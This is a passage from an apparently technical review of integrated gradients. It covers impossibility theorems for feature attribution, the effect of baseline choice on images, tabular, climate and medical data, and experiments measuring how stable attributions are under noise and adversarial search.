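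Integrated gradients could therefore score near chance on the recourse test for a linear model with the zero baseline, even though dividing the attribution by x − x' would recover a exactly. The test gives good evidence against reading the sign of an attribution as the direction of an effect, but weaker evidence that the attributions of trained networks contain no information about direction, because the test did not include the division. The theorem does cover the division, since it applies to every rule for reading the attributions.

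The image results are weak evidence about integrated gradients in particular, because the gradient did no better. They concern small changes to individual pixels, while most users of a heatmap care about whole regions. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a zero baseline was already the minimum, and the comparison between baselines rests mainly on the tabular data.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the end task, the question the user wants answered, and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To test whether a feature matters near the input, a user can set that feature to random values within the chosen range and see whether the output changes.

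Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features, such as ten pixels that contain a watermark. Each feature can move by 5%, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in the output. The models are 1-Lipschitz, so the output changes by no more than the largest change in any feature. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

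This figure is too low for the worst case, because it assumes that the largest change lies well inside the tested region. If the change lies in a corner, the chance that a random point detects it halves for each feature, which reduces it by a factor of 1,024 in total. The user would then need about 22 million evaluations. A grid with three evenly spaced values per feature avoids this problem, because some grid point is always close enough to detect the change. The grid takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations.

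Three evaluations are enough for a single feature, far fewer than integrated gradients usually needs. But integrated gradients covers all features at once, while the number of evaluations needed to test every combination grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no choice of points avoids this growth in the worst case. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

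### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over all models in the class. If two models in the class had the same attributions and opposite behaviour, a rule that is right for almost every trained network would still score no better than guessing. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers the whole class, and only experiments can show how often the attributions mislead in practice.

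The theorem also concerns only behaviour near the input. In the table of four models, every attribution correctly gives the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The theorem does not address how to divide that difference among the features, for example to explain why one insurance premium is higher than another.

Integrated gradients can show the direction of a feature's effect if the user already knows that the model's output either never falls or never rises as the feature increases. When the feature is above its baseline value, a non-zero attribution is positive in the first case and negative in the second, as Chen's result implies. The user still does not learn whether the feature matters near the input. With baseline 0 and input 2, the models x/2 and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) never fall and both give an attribution of 1, but the second model is flat at the input.

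The theorem also does not cover a baseline inside the range the user asks about. If that baseline differs from the input in only one feature, the feature's attribution equals the change in output, which the user could also get by running the model twice.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their argument to Liu and colleagues' (2021) analysis of cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The proof does not quite cover this case, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion either applies or doesn't. The concern is still justified. For F = 2x₁x₂ − x₁ at (1, 1) with the zero baseline, Shapley–Shubik and integrated gradients both give the first feature 0, yet removing that feature while keeping the second changes the output from 1 to 0.

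Some later work misdescribes the theorem. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads write in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. But integrated gradients satisfies both, and the theorem concerns what users can infer from such methods.

### Why completeness conflicts with local attributions

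Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that completeness conflicts with a property they call weak dependence on the input. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function w·x + b within each. A method is weakly dependent if its attributions are constant within a region and depend only on that region's w and b. The plain gradient has this property because it equals w.

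If completeness means that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x'), it conflicts directly with weak dependence, which would keep the sum constant throughout a region where the output usually changes. Srinivas and Fleuret aim for a stronger result by defining completeness more broadly. They require only that the output, or its difference from the baseline output, can be computed from the attributions and the inputs.

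Their proof uses the fact that, with n features, a region's linear function has n weights and one bias, but a method returns only n attributions. They conclude that two different linear functions must sometimes get the same attributions, so no formula can recover both functions' outputs from the attributions. This step needs an extra assumption, such as that the attributions change continuously with the weights and the bias. Otherwise, a method could encode n + 1 numbers in n numbers by interleaving their digits. Nobody could read such an encoding as an explanation, so the missing assumption matters little in practice.

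They illustrate the conflict with a model that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. This model has jumps, which a ReLU network cannot have, but F = x₁ + 3x₂ + 4·ReLU(x₁ − 1) behaves similarly without them. The table gives the integrated gradients attributions for both models with the zero baseline.

| Input | Model with jumps | Model without jumps |
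|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 4.5) |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (6, 6) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (16, 12) |

All three inputs lie in the same region, where the output is more sensitive to x₁. Yet x₂ gets more credit at (1.5, 1.5), and the two features tie at (2, 2). Srinivas and Fleuret call these results counter-intuitive, and the results are counter-intuitive for someone who wants to know which feature to change. They make sense as a division of the total, because x₂ contributed more than x₁ over the first part of the path, and that part is a smaller share of a longer path.

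The two properties do not conflict for linear models or for ReLU networks without biases, where multiplying the gradient by the input recovers the output. For other networks, Srinivas and Fleuret propose giving attributions to the biases as well as the features. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, their method gives the feature 0 and the outer bias 1, while integrated gradients gives the feature 1. Their method satisfies both properties, but a user who asks why this input scored 1 learns only that the score is attributed to a constant inside the network.

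### Why recourse conflicts with stability

Attributions can fail to guide a user even without completeness. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider a person who wants a different decision and can change their features by at most a distance δ. Recourse is a change within that distance that improves the decision enough. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever such changes exist, the attribution vector points towards one of them, regardless of the vector's length.

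They call a method robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, a weaker requirement than Lipschitz continuity. Under mild conditions, they prove that for any measure of benefit based on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move by at most 2. Moving left works if (x − 2)² − x² ≥ 1, which means x ≤ 0.75. By symmetry, moving right works if x ≥ −0.75. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though moving either way would work.

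Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem for integrated gradients with f(x) = exp(−x²), baseline 0 and a user who wants to lower the output by a given factor. The attribution is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Suppose the user starts at x = 2, wants to halve the output and can move by at most 1. The attribution is −0.98. If the user reads its sign as a direction, they will move left, but moving left to 1 raises the output from 0.02 to 0.37. Only moving right lowers it. Reading a negative attribution as advice to move right would work here but give the wrong advice at x = −2.

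A similar failure occurred in a test with profile pictures. A simple model rejected a photograph that it would have accepted with a darker background, but integrated gradients gave every pixel an attribution of zero.

Fokkema and colleagues describe integrated gradients as continuous by design. This is true for smooth models like exp(−x²) but not for all ReLU networks. For example, the attributions for |x₁ − x₂| have a jump.

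Explanations that name the nearest acceptable input have the same problem. Suppose a model rejects every point inside a circle. The shortest way out from any point other than the centre is directly away from the centre. Inputs on opposite sides of the centre therefore get opposite advice, however close together they are, so no choice of direction at the centre can make the advice continuous.

The conflict does not arise for every model. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning a straight line between any two stays inside the set, the nearest accepted input is unique and changes continuously with the user's input, so advice to move towards it is continuous and provides recourse. A linear classifier meets this condition, but Fokkema and colleagues expect few complex models to do so. They suggest returning a set of useful directions instead of a single vector. They would give up continuity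 before recourse, since a person seeking a different decision needs advice that works.

### What correlated features add

The theorems so far concern one fixed model, but users often want to learn about the data too. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. Then x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 make identical predictions on every example. At (1, 1) with the zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Implementation invariance does not require these attributions to match, because the three functions differ on other inputs. Each attribution is correct for its own model, but none shows which feature matters in the data.

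Caraker and colleagues prove a related result about ranking features by their overall importance in a model. Their theorem covers any non-negative score for each feature, such as the overall size of its integrated gradients attributions. If correlated features allow equally good models to rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking without ties can match every model. They call a ranking without ties "complete", which is unrelated to attributions adding up to a difference in output. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties.

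A feature can also get a large attribution even if it has no statistical relationship with what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) calls such features suppressors and lists integrated gradients among the methods that attribute importance to them. For example, let x₁ be a signal plus noise and x₂ the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, and with a zero baseline the attributions are (x₁, −x₂). Completeness, linearity and dummy together require these attributions. They correctly show that the model uses x₂, but a doctor would be wrong to take x₂ for a sign of disease.

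## Experiments that change only the baseline

The theorems show that the baseline can change an attribution, but not by how much in the networks people train. To measure this, researchers compute attributions for the same prediction with several baselines, keeping the model, the input and the straight-line rule for the path fixed. Any difference between the attributions must then come from the baseline.

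Changing a feature's baseline value changes its attribution even in a linear model, so some difference is certain before the experiment is run. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, use this case to argue that the attribution task has no solution until someone picks a baseline, however simple the model. Experiments can measure how large the difference is in a trained network and test whether it alters a user's conclusion. They cannot show which baseline is right, because each set of attributions is correct for its own baseline.

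### Features that match the baseline

A feature whose value equals its baseline gets zero attribution, so the black pixels of a blackbird get none when the baseline is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the same effect on a photograph of a killer whale, where the heatmap leaves out the black parts of the animal. Changing the baseline colour doesn't solve the problem, because pixels of the new colour then get zero. Being close to the baseline also reduces attribution. If two pixels have the same average gradient along the path and the baseline is black, a pixel with brightness 0.1 gets a tenth of the attribution of a pixel with brightness 1.

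Their other example is a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zeros baseline, blood sugar gets no attribution for the patient's high risk. To see what happens at other levels, let s be blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and let a made-up risk score be ReLU(70 − s)/70, which is 1 at s = 0 and falls to 0 at s = 70.

| Blood sugar | Risk | Attribution with baseline 0 | Attribution with baseline 100 |
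|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A dangerously low level of 35 appears to reduce the risk when the baseline is 0, because 35 is less dangerous than 0, but it accounts for all of the risk when the baseline is 100.

The blind spot is partly deliberate. As Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge, a baseline is meant to represent missing features, which a heatmap shouldn't highlight. In the last column of the table, the zero for a normal level is what a doctor would want. The blind spot becomes a problem when the baseline value is itself meaningful, as a blood sugar of 0 is.

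Switching to a method without a baseline setting may not avoid the problem. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that gradient × input has an implicit baseline of zero. This is a sensible comparison for climate data standardised as departures from the long-term average, because zero then stands for the average climate, but for raw temperatures in Celsius it stands for a planet at 0 °C everywhere.

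### Early comparisons on images and tables

Researchers began comparing baselines systematically around 2020. Sturmfels and colleagues used Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and tried several ways of representing a missing pixel. Each one distorts the heatmap differently.

| Baseline | How to make it | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Give every pixel the same colour. | Parts of the object in that colour get nothing. |
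| Maximum distance | Move every pixel value to whichever end of its range is farther away. | The baseline still contains much of the original image, as a crude negative. |
| Blur | Blur the input image. | Edges and fine detail get more, and smooth areas get less. |
| Uniform noise | Draw every pixel value at random from the full range. | Pixels that happen to match the noise get little. |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the input image. | Some pixels match by chance, and the noise ignores the similarity between neighbouring pixels. |

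The maximum-distance baseline removes the blind spot because every pixel value differs from its baseline by at least half the range. But near mid-grey, a pixel value of 0.49 gets a baseline of 1 and a value of 0.51 gets a baseline of 0, so in a linear model the attribution changes sign between two shades that look the same. The article's heatmaps don't show these sign changes because they plot absolute values.

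Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the pixels with the highest attributions and recording how far the class score fell. Uniform noise did well, as did an average over baselines drawn from the training images. The blurred baseline did equally well when the pixels were replaced with blurred ones. When they replaced a whole box around the centre of each heatmap, all the baselines performed about the same, only slightly better than random. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so even a random heatmap has its centre in roughly the right place. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

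In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), Haug, Zürn and colleagues ran a similar test on five tabular datasets, covering physical activity, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. For integrated gradients, they trained small networks with one hidden layer. They then replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise and measured the drop in F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

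No baseline was best everywhere. Uniform noise was one of the best baselines for images, but on tabular data both it and maximum distance often did little or no better than a random benchmark. Haug and colleagues suggest that both produce records unlike any in the data. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines did better, as did one based on the average of a sample of training records. Some of these may be nearly the same baseline, because the researchers had rescaled each continuous feature to have an average of 0, so a constant baseline of zero would be an average record.

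They also warn against using zero as the baseline for categorical features coded as numbers. If a column codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 0 is one of the categories, not a missing value. In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on tabular data, a baseline of minimum values generally beat zero, which is further evidence that zero is a poor default.

### Recent measurements

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured the effect of changing the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. Their metric, DiffID, is an insertion score minus a deletion score. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attribution and tracks how quickly the network's confidence rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and tracks how quickly confidence falls. A faster fall gives a lower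 deletion score, so a higher DiffID is better.

They compared integrated gradients with two methods that follow other paths. Guided integrated gradients first moves the pixels with the smallest gradients. Spectral integrated gradients, which they proposed, breaks the difference between the baseline and the input into components and adds the largest first, so broad shapes appear before fine detail.

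| Method | Black baseline | Average-colour baseline | Blurred baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred one nearly doubles the score of integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues present the table as evidence that their method is robust, and the method does have the smallest range and the highest average. But the table weakens their main comparison, which uses a black baseline for all three methods. The spectral path beats the straight line by 0.189 with a black baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred one, and the table gives no margin of error. The guided path comes first when the baseline is the average colour. Much of the apparent benefit of a better path therefore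 comes from the black baseline, which lowers the straight line's score.

Heatmaps can differ even when their scores fall in a narrow range, because two different rankings of the pixels can score equally well. DiffID scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. This replacement is a second baseline inside the test, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves for linear models that it can change which method scores best.

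*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports much smaller differences in an ablation of twelve baselines. On one network, baselines of all zeros, all ones, a random colour, the average colour and the median colour have deletion scores between 0.537 and 0.538. The paper develops a smoothed variant of integrated gradients, so this result may not carry over to the plain method.

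Changing the baseline did not change the finding in one medical study. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to detect depression from 19-electrode recordings of brain activity in 70 patients and 70 healthy people. They ranked the electrodes by average absolute attribution, once with a zero baseline and once with random noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. The two rankings agreed closely, and Šarčević and Frid call the main patterns "reasonably stable".

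This is a mild test because the researchers had rescaled each electrode's signal to average 0, so the noise varies around the zero baseline. They also averaged absolute values over time, subjects and repeated training runs. In a linear model, both baselines would then rank the electrodes mainly by the size of their coefficients, even if the attributions for a single recording differed greatly. The paper is also inconsistent about what it compared, since its results section describes the alternative to zero as subject-specific baselines rather than noise. The finding supports the overall ranking of electrodes, but not the explanations of individual recordings.

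Changing the baseline did change the conclusion for *scATD*, which predicts from the activity of a cell's genes whether the cell will resist a cancer drug. With a zero baseline, each gene appeared to affect resistance in only one direction. When the baseline was the average activity instead, the same gene could raise or lower the predicted resistance, depending on its activity.

The formula explains this if the activity values are never negative. If a gene's activity always raises predicted resistance, its attribution can be negative only in cells where the gene is less active than the baseline, which is impossible when the baseline is zero. The model behaves the same way with either baseline. The developers prefer the average as the baseline because a gene's normal activity is not zero. The non-zero baselines they tried ranked the genes almost identically.

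### The baseline as a question or as an arbitrary setting

These results can be read as showing that choosing a baseline means choosing a question, so the answers should differ. *The Explanation Game*, which Taly wrote with Luke Merrick, develops this view for Shapley values. It draws on psychological research holding that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) phrases the question as "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is the reference input.

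*The Explanation Game* describes a moving company whose model recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. If each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model is the product x₁·x₂, for which integrated gradients and Shapley values agree. For a man who is a good lifter, lifting gets all the credit if the baseline is a man who is not a good lifter, and being male gets all the credit if the baseline is a woman who is. Both attributions are correct, but only the second shows that the model discriminates against women.

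Mamalakis and colleagues give the clearest case with a trained network. They used 80 climate simulations from 1850 to 2100. Their network takes a map of one year's temperatures and estimates the global average temperature with natural fluctuations removed. For 2022 in one simulation, it predicted 15.4 °C, and they explained this prediction using four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
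|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | The tropics and mid-latitudes, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | The North Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |

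With a baseline of 0 °C everywhere, integrated gradients shows why the Earth is not frozen, attributing this to the heat stored in the warmer parts of the globe. With temperatures from 1850–1880 as the baseline, it shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century. A researcher studying global warming with the zero baseline would miss the contribution of the Himalayas. Deep SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, gave almost the same maps as integrated gradients whenever the baseline was the same, so the baseline mattered far more than the method here.

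The opposing view is that the baseline is an arbitrary setting that users rarely justify. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, treat the usual choices as heuristics and propose a rival method to replace them. Haug and colleagues report often finding simplistic baselines, such as the zero vector, in practice, and Mamalakis and colleagues report that geoscientists typically do not discuss the baseline at all. Kim and colleagues justify their black baseline by calling it standard practice. A count of published studies that justify their baseline would be better evidence than these remarks.

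If choosing a baseline is a way of choosing a question, then baselines chosen for the same question should lead to the same conclusion, whereas they may not if the choice is arbitrary. In the climate study, the baselines for 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 are both ways to ask about warming, and they highlight nearly the same regions with opposite signs. This favours the first view only weakly, because the network is small and close to linear, and in a linear model two baselines that differ from the input in similar places must highlight similar places.

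Image classifiers fit the other view better. Black, grey, blurred and noise baselines are all meant to represent an image with no information, yet they produce different heatmaps and scores. Checking that the output at the baseline is near zero does not settle which one to use, since four baselines that passed this check gave different attributions for the product x₁·x₂. A comparison with "no information" is therefore ambiguous until we specify what a missing pixel looks like.

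Mamalakis and colleagues expect a single baseline without any signal to be enough for classification, because the classes already provide the contrast, but work on tissue slides suggests otherwise. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains networks that detect tumours from numerical summaries of small patches of a slide. A vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning among those summaries, and an average patch resembles whichever class is more common. The paper instead uses patches from slides without tumours as the baseline for a slide with one. A pathologist can then read the heatmap as showing what distinguishes this tissue from tissue without a tumour.

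### Averaging over baselines and reporting the choice

A common remedy is to draw many baselines from a distribution and average the attributions. When the distribution is the training data, the method is called expected gradients. The averaged attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues found that averaging needs more computation than a single baseline to reach the same precision, and they ask whether it only replaces the problem of choosing a baseline with that of choosing a distribution.

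*The Explanation Game* describes a hiring model whose applicants are 10% women who lift poorly, 40% men who lift poorly, and 50% men who lift well. Averaging over these applicants attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting well. Weighting all four combinations of sex and lifting ability equally attributes 0.375 to each feature. The first result might lead a reader to conclude that sex hardly matters, although the model never recommends a woman. The average output over these applicants is 0.5, which no applicant receives, so the comparison no longer corresponds to any person.

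Averaging attributions over many baselines can still give zero to a feature that the model uses. In a linear model, a feature's average attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value xᵢ and the average baseline value. A single baseline at the average would give the same attribution, so a feature whose value equals the average gets zero. If the baselines are drawn from Gaussian noise centred on the input, the average baseline is the input itself, and every feature gets an average attribution of zero, apart from the effects of clipping pixel values to their valid range.

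Martino and Tschiatschek define "no information" by the model's output instead. Their method starts at the input and changes it step by step, aiming for a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The user doesn't have to design a baseline, but the process still ends at a particular image, and the attributions sum to the difference in output between the input and that image. They accept that other targets, such as a tie between two classes, may suit other purposes.

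Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers disclose their baseline rather than search for a better one. They consider baseline dependence "the correct behaviour" and object only when researchers fail to state their baseline or present the result as the only possible one. They are inconsistent, since they also call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images. They also cite Sturmfels and colleagues as finding that zero and average baselines can give most features attributions of opposite sign, but that article reports no such comparison.

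They offer their ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Under one item, authors should state the baseline or, if they average over baselines, the distribution and the number of samples. Readers can then work out which comparison the attributions describe, but authors don't have to give a reason for their choice. The checklist's own example for integrated gradients uses a copy of the image blurred by 30 pixels as the baseline, without explaining why that is the right comparison.

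## Experiments on the stability of attributions in trained networks

The attributions for |x₁ − x₂| jump because the function has a kink along the path from the baseline. Researchers test how stable attributions are in trained networks by changing an input slightly, recomputing the attributions and measuring the difference.

Some experiments add random noise to the input or compare it with a nearby example from the data. They estimate how much attributions vary under ordinary disturbances, such as camera noise, but can easily miss the worst case because a few random samples cover almost none of the directions in which thousands of pixels can change.

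Other experiments look for a small change to the input that alters the attributions as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. A single success shows that the attributions can be unstable at that input, even if no camera would produce the change. Such instability matters most when someone has a motive to tamper with the input. A failed search does not prove stability, because a better search might succeed.

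### How to measure a change in attributions

The top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that stay among the top k after the change. Spearman's rank correlation compares the full rankings and equals 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Both measures ignore the sizes of the attributions.

The local Lipschitz estimate does take size into account. For an input x, it is the largest value found for

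‖A(x) − A(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

among inputs y within a set distance of x. If a model's output is multiplied by 10, its integrated gradients attributions and this estimate also grow tenfold, so the estimate can mislead when attributions differ in scale. Relative input stability corrects for this by using proportional changes:

(‖A(x) − A(y)‖ / ‖A(x)‖) / (‖x − y‖ / ‖x‖)

A value of 20 means that a 1% change in the input came with a 20% change in the attributions. A higher value means less stability, despite the metric's name.

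### Early results on image classifiers

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attributions stayed in the top 1,000, whether the attributions came from integrated gradients, the plain gradient or DeepLift.

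This is still far more than chance, since two unrelated rankings of 50,000 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. The noise also left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact. A pixel can drop out of the top 1,000 because a neighbouring pixel replaces it, and a person looking at the heatmap would hardly notice the change.

Changes of the same size found by search had a much larger effect. Some were designed to make the highest-ranked pixels less important, some to shift the centre of the heatmap, and some to move the attribution to a chosen region. The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the focus of the heatmap moved to a cloud above the truck, even with integrated gradients.

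Integrated gradients was nevertheless the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, both on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images. A likely reason is that it averages slopes along a line, so changing the slopes near the input affects only part of the average. But Ghorbani and colleagues compared absolute values, so an attribution that flipped from 1 to −1 counted as unchanged. Their results may understate the instability for users who rely on the sign of an attribution.

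Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for the largest local Lipschitz estimate around each of 100 MNIST digits, changing no pixel value by more than 0.1. They found that small changes to the input significantly affected the explanations from all seven methods they compared, including integrated gradients. Gradient-based methods were more stable than methods that repeatedly alter the input and observe the output, such as LIME.

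That comparison is weak evidence, because the estimate depends on the scale of each method's attributions. The search was also limited to 200 evaluations per digit, for images with 784 pixels, so it may have missed larger changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also measured stability between neighbouring examples in the data, but only for LIME and SHAP.

### Why sharp bends make attributions unstable

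In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) trace the instability to the shape of the model's output. Plotted as a height above the input space, the output of a ReLU network is a surface of flat, tilted pieces that meet at ridges and valleys. Inputs on the same piece have the same gradient, but two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a ridge can have very different gradients.

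Integrated gradients depends on the gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-feature network in which two neighbouring inputs lie on either side of a ridge, and their lines from the baseline pass through regions with different gradients. When the input moves, points on the line near the input move more than points near the baseline, so the gradients near the input are the most sensitive to a small change, unless a ridge runs along the line.

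A bend in the function alters the ranking of the slopes only if it changes the direction of the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues describe g(w·x), with one set of weights w and a curved function g, as the simplest model that an input found by search can affect. But its gradient is w multiplied by a number that depends on x, so changing the input scales all the slopes by the same factor and leaves their normalised gradient map unchanged. The instability they measured requires a network that combines several such units.

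Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that bounds the instability of the plain gradient by the Lipschitz constant of the network's output. This bound does not hold in general. Their proof divides by the distance between the two inputs, so the bound goes to infinity as the inputs converge. The function |x₁ − x₂| is a counterexample, because it is Lipschitz continuous but its gradient jumps.

### What smoothing and robust training achieved

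If sharp bends cause the instability, a network with gentler bends should have more stable attributions. Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images with networks trained in four ways:

- Ordinary training.
- Smooth surface regularization, their own method, which penalises sharp curvature of the training loss.
- Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause mistakes.
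- IG-NORM, which penalises changes in the integrated gradients attributions themselves.

One search was for changes to pixel values that would make the top pixels less important, and the other was for changes that would turn the heatmap into a chosen image. Both searches allowed changes of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 per pixel value. The table gives averages over this range for integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

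| Training | Overlap of top 20 pixels / rank correlation, search against top pixels | Overlap of top 20 pixels / rank correlation, search for a chosen heatmap | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28% / 0.65 | 27% / 0.65 | Not listed |
| Smooth surface regularization | 35% / 0.79 | 39% / 0.80 | 81.2% |
| Adversarial | 34% / 0.77 | 56% / 0.83 | 82.9% |
| IG-NORM | 66% / 0.95 | 91% / 0.98 | 49.5% |

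All three special training methods made attributions more stable. IG-NORM produced by far the most stable attributions, but its network classified only half of its training images correctly. A network that ignores its input would have perfectly stable attributions, so stability gained with such a large loss of accuracy has little value.

The improvement was larger on ImageNet. With an ordinary ResNet-50 network, the search against the top pixels left an average overlap of 35% in the top 1,000 and a rank correlation of 0.63. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the figures were 85% and 0.96.

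Wang and colleagues also ran a search on the ordinary network that targeted only the plain gradient. The inputs it found disrupted integrated gradients too, leaving an overlap of 34% and a correlation of 0.62. The search aimed at integrated gradients had done about as much damage, which fits the idea that the same bends affect both methods. However, their tables include no random noise for comparison, so any change of that size might cause some of this damage.

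Users who cannot retrain a network can smooth the attributions instead. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad, applied to the plain gradient, is Lipschitz continuous. The Lipschitz constant is proportional to the network's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the noise level, so more noise gives more stable attributions.

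*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports tests of integrated gradients on six image classifiers, three of which are transformers. Averaging the attributions over ten noisy copies of each image reduced their absolute change on all six. Relative input stability improved on the three transformers, falling from 134 to 21 on one of them. It worsened on the other three networks, rising from 30 to 141 on ResNet101, probably because averaging shrank the attributions proportionally more than it reduced their change.

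### Entropy-regularized integrated gradients

The same paper proposes a method that builds the smoothing into the attribution. Moving from the baseline to the input in small steps, it divides each change in the output among the features. Feature i gets the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope in feature i at that step and τ is a setting called the temperature. The shares always add up to 1, so the method satisfies completeness. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the features with the steepest slopes, and a high temperature makes the shares almost equal.

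When the input moves slightly, both the output along the path and the shares can change. The paper therefore splits the change in an attribution into two parts:

- The model response is the change in how the output moves along the path, multiplied by the feature's old share.
- The weight variation is the change in the shares, applied to the old movement of the output.

Suppose the output has Lipschitz constant L, its gradient has Lipschitz constant K, and the baseline is at distance D from the input. If the input moves by a small distance η, the model response is at most (L + KD/2)·η and the weight variation is at most about L²KD·η/(2τ). Raising the temperature τ lowers only the bound on the weight variation. The paper treats the bound on the model response as the amount of change a faithful method should reflect.

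The theorem does not determine which temperature τ is best. As τ grows, the method approaches an equal division of F(x) − F(x') among all features, which is very stable but gives no information about any particular feature. The paper uses τ = 3, chosen by experiment.

The paper then tested 100 ImageNet photographs with a black baseline. The table gives relative input stability for the largest change found, either among 50 random changes per image or by a search that kept the predicted class the same. The signed version, which the paper tested separately, restores the sign of the slope at each step.

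| Network | Integrated gradients, random | Entropy-regularized, random | Signed version, random | Integrated gradients, searched | Entropy-regularized, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 1.1 | 41.6 | 117.3 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 1.3 | 16.0 | 65.0 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 2.2 | 21.2 | 40.6 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 20.6 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 52.3 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 (transformer) | 134.2 | 1.6 | 10.2 | 65.5 | 4.1 |
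| DeiT3 (transformer) | 42.1 | 0.8 | 10.2 | 77.7 | 1.9 |

For EVA-02, integrated gradients has a lower ratio in the search than under random changes. This is possible because the search maximised the change in the direction of the attribution vector, not the ratio in the table.

Integrated gradients was no more stable on the transformers than on the other networks. Under random changes, the value for ResNet101, which has ReLU kinks, lies between the values for ViT-Base and DeiT3, which have none.

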